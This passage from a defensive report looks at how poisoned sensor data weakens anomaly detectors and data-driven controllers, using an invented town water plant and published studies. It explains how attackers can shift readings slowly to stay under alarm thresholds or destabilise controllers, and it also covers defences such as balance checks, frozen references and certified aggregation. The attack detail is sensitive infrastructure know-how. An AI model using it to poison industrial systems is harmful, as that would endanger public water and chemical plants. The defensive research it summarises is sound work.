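| Poisoned share if one source is compromised | 100% | 17% |
| Average poisoned share | 2% | 2% |

The average is the same, so the better choice depends on how much poison an attack needs. If serious damage takes more than a sixth of the data, six sources are much safer. If a tiny share is enough, six sources are more dangerous because an attacker has more sources to target. NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but only when the poisoned samples are few. Relying on dilution is risky, since 1,000 images among 408 million still had a strong effect in the LAION-400M experiment.

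A short allowlist is the better default for the water plant. Its detector has to learn how one particular tank and pump normally behave, so readings from other towns may add little to its training. Those readings could be more useful for testing, where a greater variety of faults helps and a bad file can't alter the detector's weights. The town can therefore keep a short list for training and a longer one for testing.

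Dependence on one supplier is a stronger objection. If the town's only approved vendor closes or suffers a break-in, the detector will begin to drift and nobody will be authorised to retrain it. CISA also warns that foreign companies may have to obey orders from their own governments that conflict with a customer's interests. The town could approve a second vendor as a backup and test that vendor's detector once or twice a year. This costs money and exposes plant data to another company, which may be hard to justify if the detector only raises alarms and the tank has a separate high-level alarm.

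Two suppliers may also be less independent than they appear. NSA suggests combining several distinct models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. If two camera makers start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in it could end up in both products. Comparing their SBOMs might reveal the overlap, but only if both makers list the network.

An allowlist can't stop an approved source from sending a bad new version, but digests limit how much the plant has to recheck. Suppose the vendor announces on 10 May that intruders had been in its systems since 1 April. The town suspends the vendor's entry and retests everything it approved after 1 April. It can keep running a version it approved in March, as long as the files still match the digest recorded then. If the town had approved the vendor only by name and kept no digests, it couldn't tell whether its copy of the March version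 had changed since it arrived.

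## What does poisoned plant data do to detectors and controllers?

Any source allowlist has to include the plant's own sensors. If somebody falsifies their readings, the vendor receives poisoned data from an approved source, with valid signatures. In laboratory studies, such data has made detectors miss attacks they used to catch, although the amount needed varies greatly with the detector and its settings. In simulation, researchers have also used falsified data to produce a controller that makes the process it controls unstable.

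### How a false reading becomes normal

The town's detector is an autoencoder, and its error is the largest gap between any signal and its reconstruction. It raises an alarm only if this error stays above the threshold for a whole window of readings. Most of the studies below scale each signal so that its normal range has a width of 1. The level in the town's tank is normally between 2 and 4 metres, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow an error of 0.4 metres.

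Suppose the detector reconstructs the level as 3.8 metres, and an attacker wants the sensor to report 2.8 so that the pump keeps running. That report is off by 1 metre, so the alarm sounds. A report of 3.5 metres is off by only 0.3 metres, so it passes and goes into the training data. Next week's detector might then reconstruct the level as 3.6 metres in the same situation and accept a report of 3.3, which the old detector would have flagged. After enough weeks, the detector might accept 2.8.

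In practice the attacker's task is harder than this, because the detector also monitors the flow meter and the pump. The attacker must also keep the retrained detector from raising false alarms on genuine readings, since those would prompt engineers to investigate. Some attackers might want false alarms, because a flood of them makes a detector useless, but the studies of industrial detectors focus on attackers who want to hide a planned attack.

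### The first study found robust detectors

Much of the evidence comes from a dataset recorded on SWaT (short for Secure Water Treatment), a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The testbed is a scaled-down plant that purifies water in six stages. The dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator values, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In some attacks, a false tank level causes the PLC to overfill or empty a tank.

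In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University in Israel tried to make an autoencoder miss ten of these attacks. Many of the false readings were far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, the level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1.0. Tests on artificial signals had suggested that poisoning could not hide deviations this large, so the researchers made the attacks smaller.

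Even then, they succeeded with only four of the ten. One of the four needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 defeated that one, and adding two related signals to the detector defeated the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

### The second study poisoned them

In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues reported much more successful attacks. Their attacker could falsify one sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. The researchers justified assuming this much knowledge by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems.

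They simulated seven SWaT attacks instead of using the recorded ones, because the dataset contains the false level during each attack but not the true level, which a real attacker would know. They had no access to the testbed, and their estimates of the true levels were too imprecise, so they applied the same falsifications to data from normal operation.

The researchers compared a simple way of calculating the poison with one that used gradients, which measure how small changes in the training data affect the detector's errors. They tried both at four *sequence lengths*, meaning the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs at once. The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and length, and the gradient method in 20. The table gives the number of poisoning samples the simple method needed. Each sample is a stretch of readings long enough to follow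 the signal's normal cycle.

| SWaT attack | False tank level | Threshold | Samples at length 2 | Samples at length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises 1 mm per second | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls 1 mm per second | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Drops below the low mark | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps above the high mark | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
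| 36 | Drops below the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

The detector retrained after each sample. If the town's weekly retraining added one sample each week, attack 36 would take a week to prepare against a detector with a length of 2, but more than seven months against one with a length of 30. During those months, drift could undo the poison or an operator could notice the odd readings. On artificial signals, many attacks required several times as much poison as original training data.

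The two studies disagree about whether adding signals to the detector prevents poisoning. In the 2020 study, adding a valve and a pump to the detector's signals stopped the poisoning for attacks 33 and 36. In the 2021 study, the detector used the same four signals for those attacks, but the poisoning worked. The researchers had changed the attack data, the scaling and the training procedure between the studies, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Adding signals may still help, but the town shouldn't rely on it.

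### Settings that make poisoning harder

Lowering the threshold was an effective defence. For attack 7, lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more samples, and below a certain point the poisoning failed. A loose threshold helped slow attacks most. At a threshold of 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 needed only one or two samples at any sequence length, because a level that moves 1 mm per second produces little error.

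A lower threshold can cause more false alarms, but Kravchik and colleagues found that on SWaT it could go as low as 0.05 without causing any. In the town's tank, that would be an error of 10 centimetres. SWaT's normal data covers only a week, so a plant with seasonal changes, wear and replacement sensors may need a higher threshold.

A longer sequence length was the second defence. To measure its cost, the researchers used the *F1 score*, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If TP is the number of attack readings a detector catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false alarms, then

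F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

missed-attack rate = FN / (TP + FN)

A detector that catches 70 of 100 attack readings and raises 10 false alarms has a missed-attack rate of 30% and an F1 score of 140/180, or about 0.78 out of a possible 1.

Raising the sequence length from 1 to 40 reduced the average F1 across all the SWaT attacks from 0.846 to 0.824. This is a small loss, given that the longer sequence can increase the time poisoning takes from one week to several months.

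The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one with a short sequence length and one with a long one, and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. For one attack on artificial signals, poisoning took 8 samples against a detector with sequence length 2, 5 against one with length 22, and 62 against both together. The attack still succeeded, and the study did not include a test of the pair on SWaT.

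### When the plant reacts to the poison

A plant responds to a false reading, whereas a recorded dataset can't. If a sensor falsely reports a low level, the controller opens a valve, which changes the flow and affects the other tanks. The detector monitors these effects too, so an attacker has to predict them.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested data poisoning on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control settings. Their attacker falsified one flow reading for about two to three hours to force a shutdown. Without poisoning, the anomaly detector raised 73 to 349 alerts, depending on the attack. After 4 to 11 poisoning samples, it raised none for three of the four attacks. For the fourth, it raised alerts only just before the shutdown, too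 late to help an operator.

The successful attack took a lot of preparation. The same falsification could shut the plant down or do nothing, depending on its timing. Poisoning also made the plant more sensitive, so smaller falsifications caused shutdowns, and an attacker who misjudged this could trigger one too early and reveal the attack. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. The gradient method was too erratic to use.

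The researchers avoided a physical testbed because thorough experiments would have required hundreds or thousands of runs, some of them dangerous. An attacker rehearsing on a working plant faces the same problem, and each failed attempt causes a real disturbance that somebody might investigate. A good simulator would remove much of this difficulty, so it is worth protecting the design documents and process models that an attacker could use to build one.

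The 2022 evaluation added two water datasets. The simple method succeeded at all four sequence lengths on BATADAL, a simulated distribution network, and at three of the four on WADI, a scaled-down physical network.

In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues then took away some of the attacker's knowledge:

- **Training method.** When the detector learned with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights, some of the poison still worked. The paper's text gives success rates of 40% for one alternative and 28% for another. Its table lists half as many original successes as the text, which would make the rates 81% and 56%.
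- **Sequence length.** Poison designed for a short length usually worked on a detector with a longer one, but the reverse usually failed. In these tests the poison went straight into the training set, without having to get past the detector first.
- **Type of network.** Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals. It still reduced the second network's error by a similar amount, though not enough to hide the attack.

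Keeping the detector's design secret therefore gives the town some protection. But the vendor may sell the same design to many plants, and an attacker could study a copy bought elsewhere.

### Eleven detectors and a contaminated archive

A plant can also poison its own detector by accident. If nobody notices an attack, or someone records the wrong start time, attack readings can enter the archive as normal data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, Ontario Tech University, 2026) measured how such mislabeled data affects 11 kinds of detector, all of which learn from normal data only.

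The team contaminated SWaT training data in three ways. *Random injection* added attack readings chosen at random. *Similarity-targeted injection* added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. *Feature noise* added small random errors to normal readings. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data. For an eight-week training set, 1% would be about 13 hours.

The table shows each detector's average results over three runs on clean data, and its largest loss across all 12 combinations of method and amount.

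| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Clean missed-attack rate | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How crowded the data is around a reading, compared with around its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
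| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main ways in which signals vary together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram (HBOS) | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
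| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage. At 1% injection, LOF's score fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN's to 0.335 and ABOD's to 0.305. Each of those three detectors missed more than 70% of attack readings in at least one test. PCA's score never fell by more than 0.045.

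LOF, KNN and ABOD fail because they compare each new reading with a few similar ones from training. LOF trained on 50,000 readings, so 1% poisoning means about 500 attack readings. SWaT has roughly 55,000 seconds of attack, so a random sample of 500 would include about five from a typical ten-minute attack. If the false level hardly changes during those ten minutes, the attack's other readings have close matches in the training set and look normal.

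PCA models the main ways in which the signals vary together. It trained on about 277,000 normal readings, so a few thousand unusual ones barely alter those patterns. Histograms and isolation forests also summarise the whole dataset, so a small share of bad readings has little effect on them. This protects against careless contamination but not necessarily against deliberate poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work outside industrial control in which carefully chosen data distorted PCA detectors.

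The benchmark probably exaggerates how badly LOF and KNN fail. It split the readings randomly between training and testing, so one second of an attack could contaminate the training data while the next second appeared in the test. If a plant's archive contained one old attack, detectors trained on it might still detect a very different new one.

Feature noise had little effect, but the team tested it at only one strength, and random errors tend to cancel out. An attacker would more likely push readings steadily in one direction, as in the Ben-Gurion studies.

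The most robust detectors were not the most accurate. On clean data, PCA missed 31% of attack readings and LOF missed 14%. If the town had to choose between them and there was more than about a 14% chance that random attack readings made up 1% of its archive, PCA would have the higher average F1. If the chance was lower, LOF could be the better choice. An isolation forest did no worse with contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when the data was clean.

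The researchers also set the alarm threshold for every detector in the benchmark using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which a plant may lack. Engineers with such data would see LOF's score collapse before they installed the detector. Without that data, they might set the threshold on contaminated data and never learn that anything was wrong.

### Controllers calculated from data

A poisoned detector does no physical harm until something else goes wrong in the plant. A poisoned controller can cause the harm itself.

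Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of a process and design the controller from it. With newer methods, they instead vary the inputs, such as heating or pump speed, record how the process responds, and calculate the controller directly from the recording. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if somebody alters that recording before the calculation.

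They assume a process that follows

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

where x is the state of the process, such as its temperatures and levels, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices that nobody knows. The controller sets u(k) = Kx(k), so the process then follows x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k), and the engineers' task is to find a suitable K.

*Destabilisation* means that small deviations grow instead of dying out. Suppose a tank's level is its only state and is 1 centimetre from its target. After 20 steps, the deviation is about 0.01 centimetres if each step multiplies it by 0.8, but about 38 centimetres if each step multiplies it by 1.2. With several states, the eigenvalues of A + BK replace that multiplier, and the process is stable only if they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value.

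Digge and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite the recorded states, without changing the recorded inputs, so that every linear controller that looks stable on the false data makes the real process unstable. The attacker doesn't need to know A, B or the method for calculating K. In effect, the engineers design a good controller for a different process, the one described by the false data.

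The proof applies only if the process is linear, sensors measure its entire state, the experiment varies the inputs enough to reveal how the process behaves, and the attacker has access to the stored recording. The test used one simulated batch reactor with four states and two inputs, and a recording of 15 time steps. The design software reported a stable controller, but the simulated reactor's state grew exponentially. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

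The false data may be easier to detect than the researchers suggest. They describe it as difficult to detect because it obeys the rules of a valid linear process, but in their own graphs the false states grow far larger than the true ones within a few steps, and the gap keeps growing exponentially. A check against each sensor's physical range might expose that. Real equipment also has limits. A valve can't open beyond 100%, so the growth would end in an overflow, a safety shutdown or a valve stuck at its limit. Any of these could still be costly, which is a good reason to try a new controller on test equipment first.

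Plants that recalculate their controllers from historian data are exposed to this attack. The invented water plant's PLC instead starts and stops the pump at fixed levels that an engineer chose, so the plant isn't exposed.

### Would this work in a real plant?

The experiments in these studies used recordings, artificial signals and simulations, not a working plant, and several relied on the SWaT dataset. SWaT is useful because it comes from physical equipment and lets researchers compare methods on the same attacks, but it covers one small plant over 11 days. A detector that does well on it may do worse on a refinery or an ageing waterworks.

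Physical limits constrain attackers most when they work through a live sensor. The false readings reach the PLC as well as the detector, so they disturb the process, and each step of the poisoning must stay under the detector's current alarm threshold. An attacker who edits the historian or an export doesn't disturb the process, and faces the alarm threshold only if someone runs the detector over the data again before training. In this respect, archive access is more dangerous than sensor access, although signing readings early would expose later edits.

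Assuming that an attacker fully knows the detector is reasonable for a worst case but not for most intruders. The 70 failures against a different type of network suggest that a wrong guess about the design can make an attack fail. Computing time is a weaker obstacle. Each round of calculating the artificial signals took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, so even 300 rounds would take at most seven hours. Kravchik and his co-authors call this too slow for poisoning in real time, but the town retrains only once a week, which leaves an attacker enough time.

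None of the five studies reports a confirmed case of poisoned training data at a working plant. The nearest case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked nuclear centrifuges in Iran. Kravchik and colleagues cite it as a stealthy attack on a process, but it did not involve poisoning a model. The lack of cases is weak evidence about how often poisoning happens, because these are laboratory studies rather than surveys of incidents, and a successfully poisoned detector raises no alarm.

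## Can poisoned plant data be detected before training?

Some poisoned data can be detected. Before each training run, the plant or its vendor can look for readings that are unusual, disagree with another sensor or violate a physical law. These checks catch many crude falsifications, but far fewer when an attacker falsifies several signals consistently or changes the data gradually. When poisoned data is rare, most of what the checks flag is harmless.

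### Unusual values

NSA recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious data points before every training run. The simplest version checks each signal separately and removes values far from that signal's average.

Poisoned readings can distort the mean and standard deviation used to detect them. Suppose the historian holds a tank's level at 06:00 on ten mornings. Eight readings are true (two of 3.5 metres, four of 3.6 and two of 3.7), and two are false readings of 2.2 metres. The mean is 3.32 metres and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the false readings are only 2 standard deviations below the mean. A common rule, which removes readings more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, would keep them.

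*Robust statistics* are less sensitive to a few extreme values. The median of the ten readings is 3.6 metres, and the median distance from it is 0.1 metres. The false readings are 14 times that distance from the median, so they stand out. This works as long as fewer than half the readings are false.

A screen that checks one signal at a time won't detect poisoned plant data if each false reading is plausible on its own. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) made false data of this kind from recordings of water systems. In one version, they shifted the record of pumps and valves by five minutes, which left the distribution of every signal unchanged. In another, they multiplied the flows by 1.3, and each flow stayed within its normal range.

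### A second sensor

If two level sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. With three sensors, the plant can use the middle reading, so one false sensor can't move the result outside the range of the other two. But sensors of the same kind in the same place are easy to attack together.

A different kind of instrument, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, helps more. Water pressure increases by about 9.8 kilopascals per metre of depth, so the gauge should read about 39 kilopascals when the water is 4 metres deep and about 21 when it is 2.1 metres deep. If the gauge reports to a different controller, the attacker has to get into both controllers to keep the readings consistent.

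### The water balance

Flow meters provide another check, because water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise its level. For a tank with the same cross-section A at every height, the level should change over a time Δt by

ΔL = (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt / A

where Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out. The invented water plant has a meter on its inlet pipe, so it would need a second one on the outlet. If the inflow is 6 cubic metres an hour, the outflow is 4 and the tank covers 4 square metres, the level should rise by (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5 metres in an hour.

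In every row below, the water really is rising by 0.5 metres an hour.

| Readings | Reported inflow | Reported outflow | Reported rise | Expected rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 6 | 4 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | Passes |
| Level stuck at 2.1 m | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 m | Flagged |
| Level stuck, outflow falsified to match | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Every level 1 m too low | 6 | 4 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | Passes |

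In the third row, the attacker has raised the reported outflow to hide the rising water. Lowering the reported inflow to 4 would also balance the equation, but the pump normally delivers 6 cubic metres an hour when it runs, so a rule linking the pump to its flow would expose the change. The town's demand varies through the day, so no such rule protects the outflow.

The fourth row passes because the balance tests changes in level, not the level itself. A sudden error of 1 metre would be obvious in the hour when it began. An error that grows by 1 centimetre a week adds only 0.06 millimetres an hour, far too little to notice. Adding up the flows over a longer period doesn't solve this, because meter errors add up too. If the inlet meter reads 1% high, the calculated level is 36 centimetres too high after a day.

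### How well the balance check works on recorded data

Nijsse and colleagues tested using balance checks to decide whether to accept training data. Their software learned two types of rule from attack-free recordings: how much flow to expect when a pump or valve is on or off, and how a tank's level should respond to the measured flows. It rejected a batch if more than 1% of the rows broke a rule.

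The table shows the results for four types of batch. For the *replayed* batches, the attacker mixed recorded attacks into normal data. For the *adjusted* batches, an attacker who knew the rules then changed the sensor readings as little as possible to satisfy them.

| Dataset and number of rules | Fabricated batches accepted | Replayed batches accepted | Adjusted batches accepted | Honest batches rejected |
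|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 9 rules | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| SWaT, 5 rules | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| WADI, 7 rules | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| BATADAL, 10 rules | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

With nine rules on SWaT, the check caught 95% of the replayed batches but only 37% of the adjusted ones. Some adjustments were clumsy. In one batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would probably have caught.

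The absence of false rejections is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the false rejection rate is low. Even if the 25 honest batches were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The SWaT batches also came from less than a week of normal operation, so they contained no seasonal change or genuine faults.

The rules can expose an attack only if it affects something the plant measures. Five rules exposed 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks, and nine exposed 20. The share of attack data rows exposed rose from 10% to 82%, but most of that increase came from a single ten-hour attack. The researchers had relaxed their criteria for accepting rules after the smaller set missed that attack, so the count of 20 attacks is the better guide. On WADI, which has no meters for consumer demand, the software found no reliable tank balances, and the rules exposed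 only 3 of 14 attacks. On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found three weak balances and accepted every batch.

The balance check does well on SWaT attack 16, which is easy to hide from a loosely set autoencoder. The reported level falls by only 1 millimetre a second, but that adds up to 3.6 metres an hour, while the flow meters show the tank filling.

### Drift or poisoning?

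A slow attack is much harder to distinguish from drift. NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely drift and abrupt change more likely an attack, assumes that attackers want a quick and significant effect. But both causes can produce both kinds of change:

| | Gradual change | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cause | Demand grows over the summer | A new sensor reports in feet |
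| Poisoning | False readings move by 1 cm a week | Someone adds a block of false readings to the historian |

The rule helps against an attacker who edits the archive carelessly, but not against one who keeps each change below the detector's alarm threshold.

Research on drift also gives little support for judging a change by its speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, gradual drift, in which old and new patterns alternate for a while, and incremental drift, in which one pattern changes continuously. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) adds recurring drift, such as the difference between workdays and weekends. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) reports that changes in load can cause gradual or abrupt drift in power grids. The paper also describes a drift detector that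 finds abrupt changes but performs poorly on gradual ones, so a plant relying on it could miss a slow attack.

A *frozen reference set* helps detect slow changes. The plant chooses a period when engineers have confirmed the readings by other means, and compares all later data with it. Suppose the average level at 06:00 in the reference week was 3.60 metres, and the plant flags any difference of more than 5 centimetres. If an attacker with access to the historian lowers the stored readings by a further 1 centimetre each week, the plant flags the data in week 6. If the plant compared each week only with the previous one, it would find a difference of 1 centimetre every time and would still accept the data after half a year, when the readings would be 26 centimetres too low.

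Real drift triggers the same alarm. If people water their gardens at night as summer approaches, the true level at 06:00 might also fall by 1 centimetre a week. Some sensors drift much further. Nijsse and colleagues found that readings from SWaT's chemical analysers had shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings, and left them out of the detector's training. That avoids false alarms, but the detector can no longer use those signals to spot tampering with the water's chemistry.

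Someone has to measure the depth in the tank to find the cause. If it matches the stored reading, the process has changed and the plant can approve a new reference. If it doesn't, the sensor may be worn or someone may have tampered with the data, and an engineer has to inspect the equipment and the records.

Updating the reference automatically would defeat its purpose. With a new reference every 13 weeks and the same 5-centimetre limit, an attacker could still move the readings by 20 centimetres a year.

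The reference also needs a measurement that the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker falsifies the live sensor instead of the archive, the PLC keeps the false level within the normal range. The stored levels may then look normal while the true level rises. Comparing the sensor's readings with the pressure gauge's would reveal the growing gap.

### Why most flagged data is harmless

Suppose a week of data contains 10,000 windows, each about a minute long, and 10 of them are poisoned. A screen detects 90% of poisoned windows and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 9 poisoned windows and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so the share of flagged windows that are poisoned is

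9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

An engineer would have to review about 109 flagged windows to find 9 of the 10 poisoned ones. In a week without an attack, all of the roughly 100 flags would be false.

Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 47% of flagged windows would be poisoned. Perfect detection with the original false alarm rate would raise that share to only about 9%.

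Adding a second check could improve the results further. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 89% of the windows flagged by both checks would be poisoned, but the two checks would both flag only 81% of the poisoned windows. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a pump test could confuse both. Grouping neighbouring windows into events would also save work, since one pump test might account for dozens of flags.

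Judging a whole batch at once avoids many false alarms but can miss small amounts of poison. Ten windows in 10,000 are 0.1% of the data, so the batch could pass the 1% limit that Nijsse and colleagues used even if every poisoned row broke a rule. Their SWaT tests used much more poison, with attack data in 25% of the rows. Small amounts can matter, though. In the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, 1% of randomly chosen attack readings halved the sequence autoencoder's F1 score.

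### When several plants train one detector

One plant rarely has enough examples of unusual operation to train a detector alone. In *federated learning*, several plants train a shared detector without exchanging their data. Each plant trains a copy on its own readings and sends the changes in the model's weights, called an *update*, to a coordinator, which combines the updates. The coordinator can't see the readings, so if poisoned readings produce a harmful update, it can't trace the harm back to them.

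Most defences examine the updates. Nijsse and colleagues compared seven ways of combining updates, using SWaT data to simulate a group of ten plants, three of them malicious. The attackers wanted the shared detector to miss particular attacks. The last column shows the loss in *recall*, the share of those attack readings that the detector catches, across four kinds of poisoned data.

| Method | How it combines updates | Poisoned updates accepted | Recall lost, in percentage points |
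|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Takes the average | 100% | 6.0–8.6 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 100% | 4.2–6.2 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks very large updates | 100% | 2.7–6.5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest 20% for each weight | 34% | 1.4–5.3 |
| Krum | Uses the single update closest to its neighbours | 0% | 9.2 |
| FLTrust | Favours updates similar to one trained on trusted data | 8–11% | 1.4–2.0 |
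| FoolsGold | Penalises plants whose updates stay too similar to each other | Up to 100% | Up to 6.0 |

Krum rejected every poisoned update but still had the largest loss, because it uses only one plant's update and discards the rest. FLTrust did best, but it requires the coordinator to have its own clean data. Under FedAvg, the detector's overall F1 score didn't fall, so an operator watching only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

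Checking the training data with balance rules recovered an average of 78% of the lost recall across five of the methods (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). About 55% came from forcing attackers to adjust their data, which weakened the poison, and the rest came from rejecting batches. The data check accepted every attacker who trained on honest data and then altered the update, so a coordinator needs to check both the data and the update.

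The plants can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their data obeys the rules without revealing their readings. A prototype checked 32 randomly chosen rows out of 1,024 and took 12 seconds to produce each proof. It rejected 99.8% of replayed batches and 1.5% of honest ones. However, the proof doesn't tie the update to the data, so a malicious plant could prove that one batch is honest and train on another.

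Singh and Roy (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, report that their federated learning system for industrial devices detects 97.8% of intrusions, or 93.2% when 30% of the participants are malicious. These rates don't measure how well it detects poisoned data. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants reversed some of its labels. The combined detector's accuracy remained stable, and the coordinator could measure a drop in the attacker's own accuracy. But the test used ordinary network traffic, and reversed labels are a crude form of poison. Poison that targets only a few attacks, as in the SWaT tests, may not cause a measurable drop.

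### Training separate models on separate data

Another approach is to assume that some poisoned data will get through and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or removing one training sample affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

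Suppose 50 detectors examine some readings, and 38 vote "attack" while 12 vote "normal". If an attacker changes 12 of the 38 votes, "attack" still wins by 26 to 24. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result can't change as long as the number of changed votes is at most

⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For a 38 to 12 vote, the limit is 12 or 13, depending on who wins a tie. This is called a *certified defence* because the guarantee holds for any poisoning method.

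The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained without any poison. But it only means that poison didn't decide the vote. If most of the detectors would have been wrong without poison, the guarantee applies to a wrong answer.

The guarantee's strength varies greatly with the task. With handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images, but with a harder set of photographs, the limit was only nine. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, so a limit of 12 covers only six altered samples. Levine and Feizi also describe a stronger version for cases where only the labels are in doubt, in which each model learns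 from all the unlabelled data but uses the labels from only one part. This might suit a plant where operators trust the sensors but not the record of which periods were normal.

With plant data, one false reading can easily reach several models that are meant to be trained on separate data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that sequence detectors use overlapping windows, so one reading appears in many of them. If each window holds 30 readings and the plant assigns windows to detectors at random, a single false reading could affect up to 30 detectors, far more than the 12 votes in the example. The plant should assign whole days to detectors and discard any window that crosses midnight, so that one altered day affects only one detector. The detectors also can't share a scaling file calculated from all the data, since one extreme false reading could change the input to every detector.

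The models' training sets can overlap by design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each sample to several models in a fixed pattern and obtains a stronger guarantee by accounting for the overlap.

Dividing the data leaves each detector with little to learn from. Eight weeks of data divided among 50 detectors gives each one just over a day, which may not include a weekend or a maintenance visit.

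Long attacks are a more serious problem. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, base their guarantee on how long an attack lasts instead of how many samples it changes. Each period, they train a new model on the latest *n* periods, and the latest *k* models vote. An attack lasting *d* periods can affect at most

min(d + n − 1, k)

models. If each weekly detector learns from eight weeks of data, a six-week attack can affect 6 + 8 − 1 = 13 of them. With votes of 38 to 12, that could produce a tie, and a seven-week attack could reverse the result. If each detector learned from only one week, a six-week attack could affect only six votes.

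With 50 weekly detectors, however, the oldest would be almost a year old and might no longer recognise normal operation. Wang and Feizi tested their method on news headlines, not plant data. Adding older training data lowered a model's accuracy on world news from 59% with the latest month to 26% with the latest twelve months.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't choose the dates on their data. An intruder who can backfill the historian could insert false readings across a year of data in one night. Signing the data each week would prevent that.

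### What removing rare faults costs

Real faults often look like poisoned data. If the invented tank leaks 1 cubic metre an hour, its level rises by 0.25 metres an hour instead of 0.5, and the balance check flags an accurate record.

How much harm it does to remove such data depends on the model. An anomaly detector should learn only from normal operation, so leaving out the leak is correct. But some normal events are also rare, such as firefighters drawing a large amount of water. If the screen removes them, the detector will probably raise a false alarm the next time one happens. Removing rare data does more harm to a model that predicts equipment failures, because it needs examples of faults.

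A low false alarm rate can hide this loss. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 unpoisoned windows removes 100 of them. If 40 of those are the plant's only record of a failing pump bearing, the model will not learn to recognise that failure, yet the screen will still meet its target. The vendor should therefore measure separately how many known faults and rare events the screen removes.

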